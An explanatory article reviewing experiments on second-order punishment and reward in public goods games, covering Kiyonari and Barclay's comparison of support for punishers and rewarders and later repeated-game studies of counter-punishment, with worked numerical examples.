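# Punishing non-punishers or rewarding punishers: the experimental evidence

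## The problem of people who leave punishment to others

Second-order punishment means punishing someone for how they used, or failed to use, a chance to punish somebody else. The idea comes from the study of cooperation in groups that have no outside authority and rely on their own members to discipline cheats. A member who disciplines a cheat has to spend money or effort, or face a quarrel, while the whole group benefits from the better conduct that follows. Each member therefore does best when somebody else does the punishing. Researchers call a member who leaves punishment to others a second-order free rider, or a non-punisher.

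The two obvious remedies are to punish non-punishers and to make punishing worthwhile by rewarding punishers, trusting them more or preferring them as partners. A common summary of the experiments is that the first remedy is weak and the second strong. This view comes largely from Kiyonari and Barclay (2008). *Cooperation in social dilemmas* found that second-order rewards did better than second-order punishments. Judging the summary requires some knowledge of the games used in the experiments.

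### The public goods game

Most of the experiments start from the public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players, whatever each of them put in. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, used standard numbers with students at the University of York: four players, 20 points each per round, and 0.4 points back to every player for each point that anyone contributes. If cᵢ is what player i contributes, that player's payoff is

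payoff of i = 20 − cᵢ + 0.4 × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄)

Each point a player contributes earns the group 1.6 points in total but returns only 0.4 to that player. Each player ends the round with 32 points if all four give everything, and with 20 if nobody gives anything. But a player gains 0.6 points by keeping a point, whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about her own earnings will keep all 20.

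In the version with punishment, players see what the others contributed and may then pay to reduce their payoffs. Each point spent in York took three from the target, a punishment ratio of 3. Purely selfish players would not punish in a game played once, because they would gain nothing from the points they spent. The same holds for the last round of a longer game and, reasoning backwards, for every earlier round. However, Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that players punished free riders heavily even when they had nothing material to gain, and punished them more the further the free riders fell short of the group's standard.

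### One round in numbers

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara contribute all their points and David contributes none. The pot holds 60 points and pays 24 to each player. The three contributors have 24 points each and David has 44. He would have had 32 if he had contributed like the others, so free riding earned him an extra 12.

Anna and Ben each spend 4 points on punishing David. This takes a total of 24 points from him and leaves him with 20, well short of the 32 he could have had. Anna and Ben are also left with 20. Clara contributed as much as they did but spent nothing on punishment, so she still has 24. If the punishment leads David to contribute everything next time, Anna, Ben and Clara will each earn 8 points more than in this round.

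Clara's 4-point advantage illustrates the second-order problem, but how much harm she has done is less clear. One punisher spending 4 points would have cut David's earnings to exactly 32, what he would have earned by contributing, and a fifth point would have made free riding a losing choice. In a repeated game, a single player could spend those 5 points and gain 8 in the next round. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, a review of the field, note that punishing may often resemble a volunteer's dilemma, in which a person can benefit from acting alone but would rather someone else did it. In that case, Clara is betting that Anna and Ben will punish David. Once they have, another 4 points from her would reduce his earnings to 8, but he would already have been better off contributing.

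Punishment also cut the four players' combined holdings from 116 points to 84, barely more than the 80 they would have kept if nobody had contributed. Whether later cooperation makes up for such losses depends heavily on the setting. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran the game under 360 conditions with 7,100 people. The option to punish raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had in the first wave of experiments, but its effect on a standardised measure of group earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. Whether players could talk to one another was the best single predictor of that effect. A remedy that gets more people to punish can therefore leave the group poorer.

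### Where the idea came from

The economist Mancur Olson had argued in 1965 that self-interested people will not work for a common goal without "selective incentives", meaning private rewards for joining in or private penalties for staying out. The sociologist Pamela Oliver took up a question he had neglected, which was why anyone would supply the incentives. In the model that Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, set out, a person cooperates if

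R + N > expected cost of cooperating − expected gain from cooperating

where R is the reward for cooperating and N the penalty for refusing. In the York game, contributing 20 points brings back 8, so R and N together must exceed 12. It makes no difference to the person deciding which of the two supplies the 12.

The person who supplies the incentive faces the same kind of decision, weighing what she will gain from other people's improved conduct against what the incentive costs her. Everyone shares in the improvement, so supplying incentives is itself a public good and open to free riding. Both remedies go back to a single page Oliver published in 1980, where she added a second reward, R′, and a second penalty, N′, for the people who control the first pair. Her example was workplace charity drives, whose organisers give business leaders lunches and thank them in newspaper advertisements so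 that the leaders will use promotions and working conditions to get their employees to give. For Clara, in a round with no rounds after it, R′ and N′ together must exceed 4.

In 1986 the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi treated a sanctioning system as a public good and showed in the laboratory that people will pay to support one. In the same year, the political scientist Robert Axelrod used the name "metanorm" for a norm of punishing people who fail to enforce another norm, and studied it in an evolutionary computer model. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed the problem mathematically in 1992. Henrich and Boyd (2001) recount that punishing can spread at first if it benefits the punisher, but never beyond a modest share of the population, and that if it leaves the punisher worse off, cooperators who do not punish can exploit those who do. Boyd and Richerson's best-known result is that punishment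 can sustain any behaviour, useful or harmful, rather than cooperation in particular.

Punishing non-punishers is also costly, so the same problem arises at the third order, the fourth, and so on. This endless regress led some researchers, including Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017) in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, to study common punishment funds instead.

### Closing the gap with a fine or a reward

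A 4-point fine on Clara would remove her advantage, and so would a 4-point reward to each of the two punishers. The fine would cost 1.33 points if each point spent on punishment took 3 points from her, while the two rewards would cost 8 points in total if each point spent gave the receiver one point. Alsobay and colleagues varied punishment from 1 to 4 points of damage per point spent, and rewards from 0.5 to 1.5 points of benefit. Over those ranges, the fine would cost between 1 and 4 points and the two rewards between 5.3 and 16 in total. Much of the difference in cost therefore comes from the rates the experimenter chooses.

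The cost of rewards and fines also depends on how many people receive them. Rewards go to everyone who cooperates and fines to everyone who does not, so Oliver calculated that, for payments of equal value, rewards are cheaper when fewer than half the group cooperate and fines are cheaper when more than half do. The same rule applies to rewarding people who punish and fining those who don't. The table shows the cost in points of offsetting the 4 points a contributor spends to punish David, depending on how many of the three contributors punish him.

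| Contributors who punish | Reward every punisher (1 point gives 1) | Fine every non-punisher (1 point removes 1) | Fine every non-punisher (1 point removes 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 1 of 3 | 4 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 2 of 3 | 8 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 3 of 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

With a ratio of 3, fining is cheaper than rewarding once at least one contributor punishes. When everyone punishes, the threat of a fine is enough and costs nothing, while rewards must be paid every round.

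Fines therefore look better if only the cost to the payer is counted. However, the fine on Clara destroys 5.3 points in all, her 4 and the 1.33 spent on imposing it, while one-for-one rewards destroy none. The payer may also be a member of the group. If Anna pays for the fine, she drops to 18.7 points, and Ben, who left the punishing to her, is now ahead of her, as Clara was before. Oliver added that people often react badly to punishment: they may no longer want to benefit those who punished them, or they may retaliate, which adds to the punishers' losses.

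### Different responses to people who punish

After Anna and Ben punish David, he and others can respond to what the three contributors did. Their responses can encourage or discourage punishment.

| Response | Example | Effect on the incentive to punish free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing a non-punisher | Ben fines Clara for sparing David | Raises it |
| Punishing misdirected punishment | Ben fines someone who punished Clara for contributing | Protects contributors; gives no reason to punish free riders |
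| Counter-punishment (revenge) | David fines Anna for punishing him | Lowers it |
| Second-order reward | An observer pays Anna and Ben | Raises it |
| Trust | An observer entrusts more money to Anna than to Clara | Raises it, if Anna expects it |
| Partner choice | An observer picks Anna over Clara for the next game | Raises it, if being picked is worth something |

The three kinds of punishment in the table can all occur in the same stage of an experiment, and adding them together hides their separate effects. Suppose Ben spends 1 point on fining Clara while David spends 2 on revenge against Anna. Clara now has 21 points, Ben 19 and Anna 14. Ben has punished the non-punisher, as the theory recommends, but Clara is further ahead of Anna than before. An experimenter who reported only that players spent 3 points on "second-order punishment" and that fewer people punished in the next round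 could not tell whether fining non-punishers had failed or revenge had outweighed its effect. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2025), a theoretical study, distinguishes the problem of cooperators who leave the cost of punishment to others from that of targets who retaliate.

The York experiment provides good evidence about revenge but none about punishing non-punishers. In the second stage, only players who had been punished could act, and only against those who had punished them, so nobody could punish a player who, like Clara, had left punishment to others. Players who had punished a below-average contributor lost about as much to revenge as players who had punished someone else (1.9 points against 2.6 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Contributions were somewhat higher than without punishment, but not significantly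 so.

The motive for fining Clara is also unclear. She failed to punish, but she ended the round with the most points too, so a player who fines her may only want to bring her down to the level of the rest. Raihani and Bshary take this possibility seriously, and describe an experiment by Raihani and McAuliffe in which one player could steal from another. The victim always lost the same amount, but depending on the condition, the thief ended up poorer than the victim, equally well off or richer. Victims punished mainly when the thief ended up richer. To show that people punish the failure to punish, an experimenter needs to compare how players treat a non-punisher with how they treat someone equally well off who never had the chance to punish.

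Rewards need equally careful targeting. Raihani and Bshary report that in some societies people punish cooperators as often, or almost as often, as they punish defectors. A bonus for everyone who punishes would also go to people who punish cooperators.

### Measuring trust, and asking about every case

To find out whether people trust punishers, researchers often use the trust game. One player, the sender, starts with, say, 10 points and may pass any number of them to a receiver. The experimenter usually triples the amount passed, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender passes 6 points, the receiver gets 18. The sender then finishes with 13 points if the receiver returns 9, and with 4 if the receiver returns nothing. Since the receiver doesn't have to return anything, the amount sent serves as a measure of trust. Researchers tell senders beforehand whether the receiver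 punished a free rider, then compare how much senders pass to receivers who did and receivers who didn't.

Someone who sends money may profit from it, whereas someone who gives a reward gets nothing back. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a sender who approves of Anna might pass her more points out of gratitude, without expecting more in return. The amount that receivers send back is a separate measure, which shows whether punishers deserve the trust.

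Some of the situations that matter most seldom arise on their own. A group in which exactly one contributor fails to punish may occur only a handful of times in a session. Under the strategy method, participants say in advance what they would do in every possible situation. For example, they say how much they would spend on fining Clara if both other contributors had punished David, if only one had, or if neither had. The experimenter then applies the answer for the situation that actually occurs, so each answer can cost real money. This yields a decision from every participant about every case. The drawback is that people answer calmly and see the cases side by side, which may make them more consistent than they would be if they were reacting to events during a game. That could matter a good deal for punishment. Kamei and Tabero had some of their participants play in teams of three that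 discussed each decision in a chat window, and found in the logs that both punishment and revenge were linked to emotion, such as anger at an outcome.

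## Kiyonari and Barclay's direct comparison of second-order rewards and punishments

Toko Kiyonari and Pat Barclay ran three experiments to find out whether people will pay to support those who enforce cooperation. In *Cooperation in social dilemmas*, participants could lend this support by rewarding people who had enforced cooperation or by punishing people who had not. Some enforcers punished free riders and others rewarded cooperators. The results depended on the kind of enforcer, a distinction missing from the common summary that second-order rewards work and second-order punishments don't.

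### The game and the partners

The participants were Canadian students. They first played a public goods game, then had a chance to sanction the others for cooperating or failing to cooperate, and then could sanction them for how they had used that chance. All three experiments were variations on this sequence, which Barclay and Kiyonari later described in a chapter of Van Lange, Rockenbach and Yamagishi's *Reward and Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2014).

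To test support for punishers, Kiyonari and Barclay gave each student three partners, much like Ben's in the earlier example. One was a free rider, like David. The other two had both cooperated, but one had punished the free rider, like Anna, and the other had left him alone, like Clara. The student knew all this when deciding whether to spend money on either cooperator. Since both had cooperated, any difference in how the student treated them must have been due to how they had treated the free rider or what it had cost them.

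Ordinary repeated games rarely allow such a clean comparison. Someone who fines Clara in the sixth round may be objecting to her failure to punish in the fifth, but may also be retaliating for something she did earlier or objecting to her contribution. Barclay had earlier searched the data from a standard public goods experiment for players who punished a group member for not having punished in a previous round. He found no unambiguous case, which may have been because nobody did it or because he could not recognise it in that game. Kiyonari and Barclay's later design removed much of that doubt.

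### Support for rewarders, none for punishers

The table sets out the results by what the enforcer had done and by how participants could have supported it.

| What the enforcer did | Did participants reward those who did it? | Did participants punish those who did not? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded cooperators | Yes | Yes |
| Punished free riders | No | No |

Participants' use of second-order incentives depended on whether the first-order incentive was a reward or a punishment. They were quite willing to punish people who had failed to reward cooperators, but they did not reward people who had punished free riders, even though second-order reward was supposedly the strong remedy.

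The experiments contradict the idea that group members will sustain punishers by rewarding them. The study's subtitle, "free riding may be thwarted by second-order reward rather than by punishment", refers instead to an arrangement in which people reward cooperators and are themselves rewarded for doing so, without anyone having to punish free riders.

In their 2014 chapter, Barclay and Kiyonari cite the experiments as a case in which people who could both reward and punish used the two about equally at first. As a group, then, the students were as ready to punish free riders as to reward cooperators, yet they gave no support to other people who punished free riders. A simple objection to punishment therefore doesn't explain the lack of support. Paying to punish a free rider and paying to support someone else who does so are evidently separate inclinations, so evidence for one isn't evidence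 for the other.

Participants also rated their partners. Kiyonari and Barclay found that people approved of punishers no more than of non-punishers. In a later account of the study, Van Lange and colleagues report that participants rated punishers significantly less favourably. Giving a rating cost nothing, so a wish to save money can't explain why punishers were rated no better than non-punishers.

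In Oliver's terms, Clara would gain by following Anna's example only if the extra reward for punishers (R′) and the extra penalty for non-punishers (N′) totaled more than the 4 points that punishing costs. The experiments showed no sign that either was above zero.

For people who reward cooperators, both incentives were positive, but that doesn't settle whether rewarding leaves them better off overall. Suppose Anna spends 4 points on rewarding Ben and Clara, and the group's later rewards and punishments earn her 3 points more than if she had rewarded nobody. She is still 1 point worse off for having rewarded. To keep people rewarding one another, the gain from being treated better than non-rewarders has to cover the cost of rewarding.

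### Whether non-punishers had an excuse

Clara may have punished nobody because she did not think David's behaviour was bad enough, or because she expected Anna to deal with it. If the students gave her the benefit of the doubt, their failure to punish her would be weak evidence of how people treat someone who refuses to do her share.

Kiyonari and Barclay included a case in which the non-punisher was clearly unwilling to use sanctions to support cooperation. Participants still punished her no more than they punished the punisher, and they still did not think better of the punisher. Uncertainty about the non-punisher's motives therefore can't explain the leniency toward her.

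Participants may have understood Clara's refusal and thought it harmless because another group member had already punished the free rider. In the earlier example, further punishment from Clara would only have made David poorer. Participants who reasoned this way might have judged her differently if her refusal had left David unpunished.

In their chapter for a book edited by Van Lange and colleagues, Barclay and Kiyonari acknowledge that punishment of non-punishers can occur, and give two examples from politics. The American senator Joseph McCarthy accused people of communism for failing to denounce suspected communists, treating that failure as evidence of their sympathies. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 extended the United States embargo on Cuba to companies that did not observe it. A company that kept trading with Cuba weakened the embargo for everyone who observed it.

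A public goods game among strangers has no camps, so Clara's inaction reveals no allegiance. Her inaction also doesn't weaken anyone else's punishment. At a ratio of 3, Anna's 4 points take 12 from David whatever Clara does. In an embargo, by contrast, one willing supplier can undo everyone else's efforts. The experiments therefore tested whether people punish non-punishers in a setting where non-punishers did little damage and revealed little about themselves. Barclay and Kiyonari suggest looking for such punishment in coalitions and wherever other people would take silence for approval.

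Loyalty may also affect how much people approve of punishers. *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking*, a 2023 study, included an experiment with supporters of the US Democratic Party in which punishing someone could signal loyalty. Participants rated punishers more positively than non-punishers in every condition. So people are not always as cool towards punishers as the Canadian students were.

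### Why rewarders might be easier to support

Barclay and Kiyonari give several reasons why people would support rewarders more readily than punishers. Rewarders tend to receive favours in return, whereas punishers face retaliation. The emotions also differ. Someone who likes people who help others can easily come to like those who reward helpers, but no equally simple feeling leads from disliking a cheat to rewarding the person who punished him. Punishment also needs a justification before it seems appropriate. Finally, rewarders make attractive partners because they may benefit whoever teams up with them, and rewarding them may be a way to compete for a reputation for generosity.

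The last two reasons should matter less when players meet for a single game and then part. They could still affect behavior, because people bring habits that have served them well elsewhere into the laboratory.

Returned favours complicate the favourable half of the results because participants were judging members of their own groups. If Anna rewards cooperators and Ben has cooperated, Ben may receive some of her money. When he rewards her afterwards, he may be thanking her for the gift rather than supporting people who uphold cooperation. When he punishes Clara for rewarding nobody, he may be annoyed that he got nothing from her.

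Punishment gives Ben no such direct benefit. In the example, he has 24 points after the contributions are shared out, and he keeps them whether or not Anna spends 4 points to punish David. He would benefit only if David contributed more in a later round, and a single game has no later round. Participants may therefore have supported the kind of enforcement that could benefit them and ignored the kind that couldn't. Asking an outsider who had received nothing from either cooperator to judge the two of them could separate gratitude from support for enforcement.

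A wish to even out earnings explains less. Anna pays to punish David and ends up poorer than Clara, so a person who wanted equality would reward Anna or fine Clara. The same person would favour someone who had paid to reward cooperators over someone who had kept her money. A wish for equality is therefore a reason to support both punishers and rewarders, but participants acted on it, if at all, only by supporting rewarders. The absence of support for punishers is more telling because neither of the two motives that could have produced such support did so.

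Support for rewarders could keep a group cooperating even if much of it comes from gratitude. Barclay and Kiyonari draw on a 2004 model by Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd, which links contributions to a public good with indirect reciprocity. Under indirect reciprocity, people who help others earn a good reputation and later receive help from third parties. In the model, contributors become more likely to receive help, and anyone who refuses to help a contributor loses her own good reputation and the help that goes with it. Separate sanctions for people who fail to reward are unnecessary because helping a deserving person counts toward the same reputation as other good deeds.

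This avoids the endless regress of sanctions, but it works only if people regard contributing as a good deed like any other. For that, they may need to see that contributing benefits the whole group and that failing to contribute does harm. An equivalent system for punishers would work only if people counted punishing a free rider as a good deed, and the Canadian students did not. If their ratings had decided who received help later, Anna would have been worse off for punishing David.

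### How much the missing support can prove

Finding no difference between punishers and non-punishers is not the same as establishing that there is none. In an imaginary experiment, 50 students each decide how much more to spend on fining Clara than on fining Anna. Suppose the true average is half a point more and the answers have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error is

2 ÷ √50 ≈ 0.28

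and the average would have to reach about 0.55 points (1.96 × 0.28) to count as statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An experiment of this size would detect the real difference only about 42% of the time. Three such experiments in a row would all miss it roughly one time in five.

Even half a point could matter, because Clara has three partners. If each of them spends half a point more on fining her than on fining Anna, and each point spent takes 3 points from the person fined, Clara loses 4.5 points more than Anna. That is more than the 4 points she saved by not punishing David. A tendency too weak for an experiment to detect reliably could therefore still remove the advantage of leaving punishment to others.

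Two features of the Canadian results make this explanation less likely. First, the experiments detected support for rewarders, so participants understood the second stage and were willing to spend money in it. This rules out many mundane reasons for finding no effect, such as a general lack of interest, though it doesn't rule out a weaker tendency to support punishers. Second, participants rated punishers significantly less favourably than non-punishers, which a small, undetected preference for punishers would not produce.

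In the experiments, punishers received neither approval nor money. They could have received one without the other, since people may find a strict ticket inspector unpleasant and still be glad that the railway pays him.

An average can also conceal disagreement among participants. Suppose 20 of 100 participants each spend 3 points on fining Clara, the non-punisher, another 20 each spend 3 points on fining Anna, the punisher, and the rest do nothing. The two women lose equal amounts, so Clara has no more reason to punish next time, even though a fifth of the participants punished her for not punishing. Barclay and Kiyonari allow for this by concluding that people do not "preferentially" punish non-punishers. Both kinds of punishment occur in other experiments. Mathew (2017) notes that when experiments allow second-order punishment, many participants use it on the enforcers instead of on those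 who failed to enforce.

### Small stakes, students and related results

Student experiments usually involve small sums, which could make second-order punishment more likely because it is cheap, or less likely because the offence is trivial. Any attempt to explain a missing effect by the small sums would also have to account for why people supported rewarders at the same stakes. One plausible explanation is that punishment needs a justification and reward doesn't. Losing a little money to a free rider may not be enough to justify punishment, so a punisher may look petty. Larger losses might improve opinions of punishers in particular, though that would have to be tested.

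Another limitation is that all the participants were students in one country. How people regard punishers may depend on local customs about who is entitled to discipline whom, and a study of one student population can't show how much those customs matter. Barclay and Kiyonari's chapter in the volume edited by Van Lange and colleagues reports that similar experiments in Japan and Belgium had matching results.

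In the Japanese experiment, Kiyonari, Shimoma and Yamagishi asked in 2004 whether people punish non-punishers in a one-shot social dilemma. They found no such tendency, according to the later chapter. They published the work as a one-page report in the *International Journal of Psychology*. The Belgian study, which Kiyonari presented with Declerck, Boone and Pollet at a conference in Kyoto in 2008, compared two kinds of one-shot game, one in which players gave to a common fund and one in which they drew on a common resource. Both games allowed rewards and punishments.

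The agreement across three countries makes it less likely that the result reflects some peculiarity of Canadian students. But Kiyonari took part in all three projects and may have reused the same materials and design choices, so the studies are not independent replications. The Japanese result also concerns only the punishment of non-punishers, which is one of the four entries in the table. Other researchers using different designs have since found that people do sometimes punish non-punishers.

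### The limits of a single round

The most serious limitation is that each group played only once. Participants had no practical reason to support punishers, because there were no later rounds in which punished free riders could behave better. They had no practical reason to support rewarders either, yet they did, so the lack of later rounds can't fully explain the weaker support for punishers. But a single round also gave participants very little experience of free riding. They saw it happen once, lost a modest sum and never found out what a group is like when nobody stops it.

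Barclay's doctoral research suggests that this experience matters. In Barclay (2005), *Reputational Benefits of Altruism and Altruistic Punishment*, people played a public goods game and then decided how much money to send to a free rider, a cooperator who had punished and a cooperator who had not. In a trust game after one round, they entrusted less to the free rider than to the others but treated the two cooperators alike. They also treated the two alike in a second study, which replaced the trust game with an exchange in which both sides sent gifts at the same time. When the public goods game lasted five rounds, however, people entrusted more money to the punisher than to the non-punisher.

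The results after one round resemble those of the direct comparison, and they come from the same circle of researchers, since Kiyonari worked in the laboratory where Barclay wrote his thesis. The change after five rounds suggests that indifference to punishers may not last once people have more experience with free riders. Barclay and Kiyonari later suggested that people may need to encounter free riders before they understand why anyone would punish them. But the five-round result concerns trust in punishers rather than rewards for them, so it doesn't show whether experience would also have led the Canadian students to reward Anna or fine Clara.

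The models of Axelrod, Boyd and Richerson, and Henrich and Boyd all rely on people punishing those who fail to punish. Barclay and Kiyonari conclude that it would be unwise to depend on any such model until someone has shown conclusively that people behave this way. This demand is reasonable for a model that treats punishing non-punishers as an ordinary human inclination, but it has less force against a model of a community in which punishing cheats is already an established duty. Strangers who meet for a single game have had no time to establish such a duty, so their failure to punish non-punishers is weak evidence of what they would do once it existed.

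## Repeated group games in which punishers can be punished back

Economists have added a second punishment stage to the repeated public goods game to see whether people support punishers after playing together for several rounds. Players contribute, punish one another for their contributions, and then punish again with some information about who punished whom. Players have used the second stage mostly to take revenge and to punish free riders belatedly, and only one of the main experiments showed clear signs that they also punished non-punishers.

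As in the earlier example, fining Clara for sparing David achieves nothing if Anna loses more to David's revenge. Players rarely state their motives, so most of the experimenters estimated how a player's second-stage losses depended on what she had done in the first stage.

### Punishing from a list

Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman of Brown University were more concerned about people who punish cooperators than about people like Clara. In two earlier experiments, 18% of the money players lost to punishment came from the group's highest contributor, who then tended to contribute less. In *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, they tested whether a second stage would restrain such punishment.

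The 128 students played 18 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each student received 10 experimental dollars a round, and taking a dollar from someone cost 25 cents. After every third round, players saw a list of how much each of the others had recently taken from below-average, average and above-average contributors, and could punish again at the same price. The list didn't show what anyone had contributed or who had punished whom, though a punished free rider could guess who had punished them. In a second version, the list covered all 16 people in the session without showing who belonged to which group.

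Non-punishers lost the least in the second stage. In the first version, a player who had punished nobody lost an estimated 32 cents in each second stage. Each dollar she had taken from below-average contributors added 29 cents to that loss, and each dollar taken from above-average contributors added 86 cents. Anna would have paid 25 cents to take a dollar from David, then lost another 29 cents on average for doing so. In the second version, non-punishers lost almost nothing, while the two kinds of punishment cost 38 and 49 cents per dollar taken.

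Players' own experience of being punished affected whom they punished. Free riders who had been punished targeted people who punished free riders, and high contributors who had been punished targeted people who punished high contributors.

The second stage still helped, because it discouraged the punishment of cooperators more than the punishment of free riders. In the first version, a dollar of second-stage losses reduced a player's later punishment of high contributors by about 70% from its usual rate, and of low contributors by about 16%. In the last round, nobody in either version punished a group's highest contributor. Average earnings were about 13.3 dollars a round in both versions, compared with 12.5 and 12.9 in the two earlier experiments. This gain was modest and did not come from pressure on non-punishers. It was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.032) but would fall just short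 of the 5% level in a two-sided test.

### Separating revenge from enforcement

In *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) separated revenge from the punishment of non-punishers by controlling what players learned. At the University of Rennes, 120 students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, and each received 20 points per round. Each punishment point removed 10% of what the target had earned in the contribution stage. One condition had a single punishment stage. Three others added a second stage in which players could punish anybody, and differed only in what players knew about the first stage. The table shows average contributions out of 20.

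| | Players don't learn who punished them | Players learn who punished them |
|---|---|---|
| They don't see who punished the others | 15.5 (single stage) | 7.2 |
| They see who punished the others | 16.2 | 10.6 |

Players contributed 8.3 points less in the top row and 5.6 points less in the bottom row when they knew who had punished them, and both differences were clearly significant. When they saw how the others had punished one another, they contributed 0.7 and 3.4 points more, but neither difference was significant. Each condition had only six groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from this information.

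Players in Rennes did punish non-punishers. A player who had given out fewer points than the others received more in the second stage, even when the model controlled for her contribution. With full information, each point by which she fell short had an estimated effect of 0.41 on the punishment she received from another player, which reflects enforcement. Each point she had given that player had an estimated effect of 0.52, which reflects revenge. Players also used the second stage to punish low contributors further.

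Pressure on non-punishers led them to punish somewhat more. With full information, players who had punished less than average gave out 0.15 more points in the next round for every point they received in the second stage. Revenge had a stronger effect in the opposite direction. When players knew only who had punished them, those who had punished more than average gave out 0.48 fewer points for every point they received.

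However, the measure of enforcement counts every punishment point, including those aimed at cooperators, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that someone spared a free rider. With full information, players who punished more than average also tended to receive more punishment in the second stage than average punishers did, so part of the pressure was to punish an average amount. The evidence is clearer in the condition where revenge was hardest because players couldn't see who had punished them. There, players who had punished others more than average received less punishment in the second stage, and those who had punished less received more. This pattern would encourage Clara to punish David.

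In a fifth condition, players had full information and five punishment stages in every round. The average player lost 41% of her contribution-stage earnings to punishment, not counting what she spent on punishing others. Average earnings stayed below 20 points throughout, so groups would have done better if nobody had contributed or punished. In one round, three players contributed 12, 8 and 12 points and the fourth contributed nothing. The first player gave the free rider 5 punishment points. He gave her 1 in return, she gave him 3, he gave her 2, and she gave him 2 more. Her 10 points took everything he had earned in the contribution stage, and his 3 took 30% of what she had earned.

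### When only revenge is possible

Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, went further than restricting information by letting players use the second stage only against those who had punished them, as in the York experiment described earlier. Non-punishers therefore could not be punished in that stage. Players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments, cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. Groups earned less than in a version of the game without punishment.

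A one-in-four chance of retaliation can make punishing unprofitable. In the earlier example, a single player could make free riding unprofitable for David by spending 5 points, and would gain 8 in the next round if he started contributing. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that David retaliates by spending 5 points, each of which takes 3 from her. Her expected loss to retaliation is 3.75 points, so her total expected cost is 8.75 and the punishment no longer pays for itself in one round.

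*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail on groups that changed members every round. The players, students at Royal Holloway in London, punished one another 136 times, and more than half of those who retaliated returned exactly as many points as they had received. Average contributions were 3.6 points out of 20 without punishment and 3.8 with punishment and revenge. In a control session where nobody could take revenge, punishment raised contributions from 6.9 to 10.4.

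Nikiforakis stated that the design fits situations in which people can't punish non-punishers or have little reason to, such as blood feuds, one-off encounters and cases where nobody sees who else has punished.

### More information and better-aimed revenge

Kenju Kamei and Louis Putterman suspected that the damage came from the restrictions on what players knew and whom they could punish. For *In Broad Daylight*, they ran eight versions of the game with 324 students at Brown, who played 15 rounds in fixed groups of four with a punishment ratio of 3. Half of the versions were treatments in which players saw everything that happened in the first punishment stage and could punish anyone, or controls for those treatments. In the other half, players learned only who had punished them, and any second stage allowed only revenge. Some versions also showed how people had contributed and punished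 in earlier rounds. The table again gives average contributions out of 20.

| | Control: one stage, punishers unknown | One stage, past punishment shown | Two stages, no history | Two stages, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players see all punishment | 14.0 | 16.7 | 14.9 | 18.3 |
| Players see only their own punishers | 14.5 | 16.5 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

Contributions were lowest in the version closest to that of Nikiforakis, where they were below the control at the 10% significance level. Either adding a history or making players wait until after the next contribution to punish back removed this harm. The version with full information, a history and a second stage open to everyone produced the highest contributions and was the only one to do significantly better than its control (p = 0.014).

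Punishment of non-punishers doesn't explain the success. Some players who hadn't punished anyone did lose points in the second stage, but most of these cases look like late punishment for free riding. Players had a reason to wait in the full-information version without a history, because their targets would never learn who had punished them in the second stage. In that version, players lost an average of 0.74 points per round to punishment in the first stage and 1.87 in the second, counting both the punishers' costs and the targets' losses. With a history, which could expose late punishers in the next round, the averages were 1.03 and 0.50.

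Kamei and Putterman also found little sign that bystanders punished those who had punished cooperators. The only hint of support for enforcers came from the full-information version with one punishment stage. In that version, players who had punished low contributors received slightly less punishment in the next round, but the effect was only marginally significant.

Revenge differed much more between versions. In the most successful one, players took revenge for only 5.6% of punishments when they had contributed less than the punisher, but for about 43% when they had contributed at least as much. Players thus largely accepted punishment for free riding but often hit back when they thought they didn't deserve it. In the revenge-only version without a history, the rate for players who had contributed at least as much as the punisher was less than twice the rate for those who had contributed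 less. For each punishment point they received, players in that version hit back harder when they had contributed less than the punisher than when they had contributed as much or more.

Kamei and Putterman suggest that seeing the whole pattern of punishment taught players which punishments the group considered legitimate. A free rider who sees that everyone punishes free riders has less reason to take it personally. This explanation is plausible but not established, because players with full information, unlike the others, also kept the same labels throughout the game and could punish anyone in the second stage. Fear of punishment by bystanders may have deterred players from misusing punishment, even if the bystanders never acted.

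### A Chinese test with less dramatic results

Fu, Ji and colleagues (2017), in *Punishment Can Support Cooperation Even When Punishable*, ran a similar comparison in Tianjin with 240 students over 15 rounds and found neither the harm nor the benefit. Some groups had no punishment and some had one punishment stage. Others had a second stage that allowed only revenge, and the rest had full information, a history and a second stage in which players could punish anyone. Contributions were higher in all three versions with punishment than without it, but adding a second stage made no significant difference to contributions or earnings. Each version with a second stage had only ten groups, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

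Players took revenge for 29% of punishments in the revenge-only version and 41% in the full-information version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both versions, the reason for the punishment affected how often players took revenge, as the table shows.

| Version in Tianjin | Revenge after punishing a lower contributor | Revenge after punishing an equal or higher contributor |
|---|---|---|
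| Revenge only | 28% | 62% |
| Full information, anyone can punish | 24% | 56% |

So players can tell justified from unjustified punishment without seeing the whole pattern. Perhaps most of the Tianjin students already agreed about who deserved punishment, since 95% of first-stage punishment in the revenge-only version went to below-average contributors.

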